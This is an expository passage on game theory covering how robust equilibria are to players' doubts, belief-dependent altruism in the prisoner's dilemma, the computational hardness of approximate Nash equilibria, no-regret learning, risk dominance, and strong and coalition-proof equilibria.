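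Kajii and Morris showed that many games with strict equilibria have no equilibrium that passes. They also gave conditions that guarantee a pass. Under one of these, an equilibrium passes if each player would keep to it when sufficiently confident that the others will, and the required confidence levels add up to less than 100%. In the story, each player will defect if they think there is at least a 20% chance that the other will, so the total for mutual defection is 40% and it passes. The total for cooperation is 160%, so this condition doesn't guarantee that it passes. Two players with the same envy (α) and guilt (β) would each need less than 50% confidence to cooperate only if β exceeded α by more than 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt rules this out.

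An equilibrium also passes if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. Mutual defection between selfish players and the coin-tossing equilibrium in the coat game both meet this condition. A mixed equilibrium can therefore survive doubts that would eliminate a strict one.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2007. They considered an analyst who knows roughly what each player wants, what each thinks the others want, what each thinks the others think about that, and so on, but only up to some level. An action is rationalizable if it is left after repeatedly removing every action that is not a best response to any belief about the actions that remain. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that if the analyst can't rule out any utilities in advance, then each rationalizable action is the only rationalizable one in some situation that fits what the analyst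 knows almost exactly.

This result doesn't affect the prediction that selfish prisoners defect, because defection is their only rationalizable action. But both colours are rationalizable in the coat game, and so are both actions in the prisoner's dilemma between guilty players. There is therefore an opposite version of the story about the phones, in which beliefs that look almost the same for many levels force both players to cooperate. Because such situations may be very unlikely, an equilibrium can pass Kajii and Morris's test and still be open to this objection. It is unclear how much the objection matters in practice, since few people think through more than a handful of these levels.

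### Beliefs about altruism

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows their own altruistic weight *w* but not the other's. The players may have different beliefs about each other, and the beliefs may be wrong. All that matters to a player's choice is their own weight and the probability *q* that they think the other will cooperate. A player cooperates if *w* is at least

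[(P − S) + *qK*]/[(T − P) − *qK*]

where *K* = (T − R) − (P − S). The first part of *K* is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and the second is the loss from cooperating with a defector.

The sign of *K* determines whether trusting the other player to cooperate makes someone more or less willing to cooperate herself. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *K* is 1, and someone with *w* = 0.5 cooperates only if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is at most two thirds, because above that she would rather take advantage. Hashidate also considers a game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, where *K* is −1. There the same person cooperates only if she thinks the chance is at least two thirds. To predict her choice in either game, an analyst who knew her altruism exactly would still need to know her beliefs about the other player.

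Players' interest in their own money can't alone explain why cooperation changes when the payoffs change but their order stays the same. Hashidate cites an experiment by Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini, in which T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1. As the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 6, the share of people who cooperated rose from 23% to 60%, although selfish players would defect in every version. The formula correctly predicts the direction of this change, since the altruism required for cooperation falls from 0.71 to 0.2 for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

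Hashidate also suggests, less convincingly, that people who distrust their own beliefs will assume the worst about others' altruism and stop cooperating. This argument ignores how the other player responds. It also conflicts with the formula when *K* is positive, because expecting less cooperation then makes a player more willing to cooperate.

When *K* is positive and both players have the same beliefs about how altruism is distributed, there is only one equilibrium in which they use the same cutoff. When *K* is negative, there can be several. In the game where *K* is −1, suppose everybody knows that weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. If people expect nobody to cooperate, cooperating requires a weight of 1, so practically nobody does. If they expect everybody to cooperate, it requires a weight of only 1/3, so everybody does. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though the game's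 payoffs and the population are the same.

Universal cooperation is stable, but universal defection lasts only as long as nobody expects any cooperation. If people expect a share *q* to cooperate, the share who do is 3*q*/(2 + *q*), which is larger than *q* whenever *q* is between 0 and 1. For example, if they expect 1% to cooperate, about 1.5% do. If people keep adjusting their expectations to what they see, cooperation spreads to everyone.

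This result requires everyone to have a weight of at least 1/3. If weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people expect a share *q* of the population to cooperate, the share who do is 2*q*/(2 + *q*), which is smaller than *q* whenever *q* is above 0. When people expect half the population to cooperate, 40% do, and when they expect 40%, a third do. Universal cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, and play drifts towards universal defection, even though two thirds of the population are as altruistic as before.

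## Can an equilibrium calculated from the right utilities still mislead?

An analyst who knows every player's utilities exactly can still calculate an outcome that the players will not keep to. That outcome may be only an approximate equilibrium, or it may be the average of play that never settles. Even an exact equilibrium may be one of several, or the players may agree to leave it together.

### Nearly in equilibrium, but far from one

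Suppose that defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma pays 3.001 instead of 5:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.001 |
| **Row defects** | 3.001, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But neither player can gain more than 0.001 by leaving mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is a 0.001-equilibrium. A program that stops searching once nobody can gain more than 0.001 could return either outcome, even though the two outcomes differ in both players' actions.

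Mutual cooperation might last if the players didn't care about a gain of 0.001 and trusted each other completely. But if Row thinks there is even a 1% chance that Column will defect, she expects to gain about 0.011 by defecting, which is eleven times as much.

In this game, a stricter tolerance solves the problem. For any ε below 0.001, both players cooperate with a probability of at most about 0.1% in every ε-equilibrium. Whether a tolerance is strict depends on the payoff units, since multiplying all payoffs by 1,000 would turn a gain of 0.001 into a gain of 1. Researchers therefore usually scale utilities to between 0 and 1.

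With three or more players, even an extremely strict tolerance may not be enough. In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) constructed games whose equilibrium probabilities encode the results of repeatedly squaring 1/2. After ten squarings the result is 1/2¹⁰²⁴, which has 308 zeros after the decimal point. Each further squaring roughly doubles the number of zeros but adds little to the size of the game.

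In the game's only equilibrium, the first player uses one strategy with probability proportional to this tiny number and another with twice that probability. A fourth player names one of these two strategies and gets a payoff of 1 if the first player uses it, so in equilibrium she always names the likelier one. If she always named the other, her expected payoff would fall by less than the tiny number, so the result would be an ε-equilibrium for an extremely small ε. Yet her strategy would be the exact opposite of her equilibrium strategy. Etessami and Yannakakis found almost the same gap between an ε-equilibrium and the true equilibrium with three players.

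Two-player games are easier to handle because the analyst can guarantee a result as close to a true equilibrium as they want by choosing an ε with a manageable number of digits.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Computer scientists describe how hard it is to find an equilibrium using a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the 1990s. These problems resemble a search through a huge number of separate paths that never branch. The searcher knows where one path starts and has to find another end, on that path or any other. There must be one, because her path has to stop somewhere, but the path may be extremely long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A method is fast in this sense if it runs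 in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and allowing a small error does not remove the difficulty. *Computing Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2006) proves that no algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in both the number of strategies and 1/ε, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

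A game with three or more players may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full. Etessami and Yannakakis defined a further class, FIXP, for such problems. They also proved that estimating a single equilibrium probability to within 0.49 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. The sum and the whole number can agree to a great many digits, and the problem had been open since the 1970s when they wrote. These classes also arise outside artificial games. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites a proof that, in one model of first-price auctions, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete.

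Methods that are guaranteed to be fast can guarantee only a large ε. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the best guarantee for two players at about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak enough that, in the original prisoner's dilemma, a method could stop at the outcome where Row cooperates and Column defects. When the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are divided by 5 to fit the scale, Row can gain only 0.2 by switching, and Column can't gain at all.

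The best known guarantee is 1/2 for three players and approaches 1 as the number of players grows, but any strategies would satisfy a guarantee of 1. Deng and colleagues proved that no fixed ε below 1 can be achieved in polynomial time for every number of players, assuming that the hardest PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported faster methods for logical puzzles that would refute a similar assumption, but the speedups are too small to contradict the assumption about PPAD.

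A slower method for two players tries every mixture that uses only a few actions. This works because, if each player has *N* actions, some ε-equilibrium always uses only about (log *N*)/ε² of them. Halving ε roughly quadruples that number, which makes the search far longer. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed that no method can do much better, given the same kind of assumption about PPAD and a second conjecture. OpenAI has reported a proof of that conjecture.

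These results all concern the worst cases among large games. Anyone can solve the coat game by hand, and many large games have a structure that makes them easy to solve. But if no computer could find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, the players probably wouldn't find one either.

### Averages of play that never settles

Many programs search for an equilibrium by simulating players who adjust their strategies each round, and then report each player's average strategy. If the two party guests keep changing coats in turn, the program reports that each guest picks either coat with equal probability. This is the correct equilibrium, even though neither guest ever chose at random in the simulation.

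When two players' interests are directly opposed, their regrets limit how much either can gain by deviating from such averages. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned per round by using the best single action in every round. Suppose Row earned an average of *u* per round and had regret *r*₁, while Column had regret *r*₂. Against Column's average strategy, none of Row's actions can earn more than *u* + *r*₁, because otherwise her regret would exceed *r*₁. Against Row's average strategy, none of Column's actions can reduce Row's expected utility below *u* − *r*₂. If both use their average strategies, Row's expected utility lies between these two numbers, so neither player can gain more than *r*₁ + *r*₂ by deviating.

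"No-regret" learning rules make regret shrink towards zero, so the averages approach an equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use a rule whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. A player can safely adopt her average strategy if she randomises afresh each time, because no opponent can exploit her by much. The average strategy is still a poor prediction of what the simulated players will do next.

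In other games, the separate averages may not be an equilibrium at all. Suppose Ann and Bob want to eat together, but she prefers the Thai restaurant and he prefers the pizzeria:

| | Bob goes to the Thai restaurant | Bob goes to the pizzeria |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the Thai restaurant** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to the pizzeria** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If Ann and Bob alternate between meeting at the Thai restaurant and meeting at the pizzeria, each of them goes to each restaurant half the time. A program that averaged each person's choices separately would report two independent coin tosses. But if Bob tossed a coin, Ann would do better by always going to the Thai restaurant, and if Ann tossed a coin, Bob would do better by always going to the pizzeria.

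No-regret rules still guarantee that the frequencies of the players' combinations of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one action and ignoring a mediator's advice. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player can gain by disobeying the advice after hearing it. Alternating between the restaurants meets both conditions and gives Ann 2 and Bob 1.5 on average.

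Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) point out in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that this weaker condition allows a coarse correlated equilibrium to include strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Suppose Ann can walk to the Thai restaurant or take a taxi, which lowers her utility by 0.5 and has no benefit. If she and Bob alternate between restaurants and she takes the taxi whenever they go to the Thai one, she averages 1.75. If she had walked there every evening, she would have averaged only 1.5, because Bob would have been elsewhere half the time. She therefore has no regrets by this test, even though walking would have been better each time she took the taxi.

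### Two correct answers that don't fit together

The restaurant game has two strict equilibria, one at each restaurant. If Ann calculates the first and Bob calculates the second, each plays their part of an equilibrium, but they eat alone and each get 0. They also miss each other if each politely chooses the other's favourite.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Ann goes to the Thai restaurant with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 1/4. They then meet on only five evenings in twelve. Ann's expected utility is 0.75 and Bob's is about 0.67, so each would rather eat together at the restaurant they like less.

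Two players with directly opposed interests don't face this problem. If each uses a strategy from a different equilibrium, the combination is also an equilibrium and gives each player the same utility as either original equilibrium.

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of which equilibrium rational players would choose. One of its principles is to prefer an equilibrium that is better for everyone, but this can't decide between Ann and Bob's two pure equilibria because they rank them in opposite orders. Another principle is risk dominance. In a game like this one, it compares the equilibria by multiplying what each player would lose by being the only one to switch. At the Thai restaurant, Ann would lose 3 and Bob would lose 1, for a product of 3. At the pizzeria, they would lose 1 and 2, for a product of 2. The Thai restaurant is risk-dominant because its product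 is larger. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would multiply both products by ten, so the comparison doesn't require Ann's and Bob's utilities to be on a common scale.

The risk-dominant equilibrium requires less trust overall. Ann is willing to go to the Thai restaurant if she is at least 25% sure that Bob will, and Bob needs to be about 67% sure that Ann will, for a total of 92%. The total for the pizzeria is 108%. Because its total is below 100%, the Thai equilibrium also meets Kajii and Morris's condition for surviving the players' doubts about one another.

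Peyton Young showed in 1993 how a population might arrive at the same choice without calculating anything. In a version with many Anns and Bobs, each person responds to a sample of recent dinners and occasionally goes to the wrong restaurant. If everyone usually eats pizza, the Anns will switch once a quarter of the Bobs they hear about have gone to the Thai restaurant. If everyone usually eats Thai food, the Bobs will switch only once a third of the Anns they hear about have gone to the pizzeria. The pizza custom is therefore easier to overturn, and when mistakes are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the Thai restaurant.

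Risk dominance can favour an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. In the stag hunt, two hunters each get 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting hares is worth 3 whatever the other does. Both would prefer to hunt the stag together, but hunting hares is risk-dominant. A hunter who switches alone loses 3 if both were hunting hares and 1 if both were hunting the stag, so the products of the two hunters' losses are 9 for hares and 1 for the stag. Liu and colleagues ran several standard learning algorithms on a stag hunt, and all of them reached the worse equilibrium.

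If eating pizza together were worth 3 to Bob, the products for the two restaurants would be equal and neither would be risk-dominant. Ann and Bob would then need a convention, such as taking turns or letting whoever suggested dinner decide. Once each expects the other to follow a convention, following it is a best response, even if it always favours the same person. An analyst can't tell from their utilities alone which convention they use.

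It is also hard to list the equilibria of a large game and pick the best. Etessami and Yannakakis note that finding the one with the highest payoff is NP-hard, and Biggar and colleagues see no principled, computationally feasible solution to the problem of multiple equilibria.

### Agreeing to deviate

Ann and Bob could solve their problem by talking, but players who can talk may also agree to abandon an equilibrium. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as one where no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. A group can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. It can also include all the players, so no other outcome is better for everyone than a strong equilibrium.

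Many games have no strong equilibrium. The original prisoner's dilemma has none because both players would gain by switching together from its only Nash equilibrium to cooperation. Liu and colleagues point out that a mediator can't help, because a player has a reason to ignore the mediator's advice whenever that advice is to cooperate.

Changing the players' utilities can create a strong equilibrium even when the material payoffs stay the same. If both prisoners put a weight of more than 2/3 on each other's money, or both have a guilt weight β of at least 0.4, neither prefers any other outcome to mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is a strong equilibrium. Both pure equilibria of the restaurant game are also strong, because each gives one of the friends their best possible result, so Ann and Bob can't use strength to choose between the restaurants.

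Aumann's definition counts every agreement to deviate, including ones the players would immediately break. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts only self-enforcing agreements. An agreement is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition could gain by a further deviation that is itself self-enforcing. Mutual defection between selfish prisoners is coalition-proof, because each would break an agreement to cooperate.

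With three players, even a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Liu and colleagues adapt an example from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston in which Ann, Bob and Carol divide five coins. Each submits a ranking of all three players. If at least two submit the same ranking, the person ranked first gets three coins, the second gets two and the third gets none. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

If all three submit "Ann, Bob, Carol", nobody can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But Bob and Carol would both gain by switching together to "Bob, Carol, Ann". Carol and Ann would then both gain by switching to "Carol, Ann, Bob". After that, Ann and Bob would both gain by returning to the original ranking.

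No other equilibrium avoids the problem. There are only five coins, so of the two players who expect the least, one expects fewer than three coins and the other fewer than two. They can both gain by agreeing on a ranking that gives them three and two. The one who gets three can't do better. The one who gets two could do better only by matching the third player's ranking, and if that were worth more than two coins, she would already have had a reason to do it alone. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing. All three players have the same values, since each wants more coins, so their conflict of interest is what prevents a coalition-proof equilibrium.

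Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that always exists. A mediator advises the players how to act, and the advice is chosen to minimise the largest average gain any group can get by deviating from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator tosses a coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates, which gives each player 2.5 on average. A player who always defected instead would gain 0.5, and so would each player if both always cooperated. By comparison, if both players are defecting, they can gain 2 each by switching to cooperation together, and if both are cooperating, either can gain 2 by defecting alone.

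The compromise is not an equilibrium, though. A player told that it is her turn to cooperate gets 0 if she obeys and 1 if she defects, so someone would have to enforce the advice. Averaging the gains of a group's members also requires measuring their utilities on a common scale.
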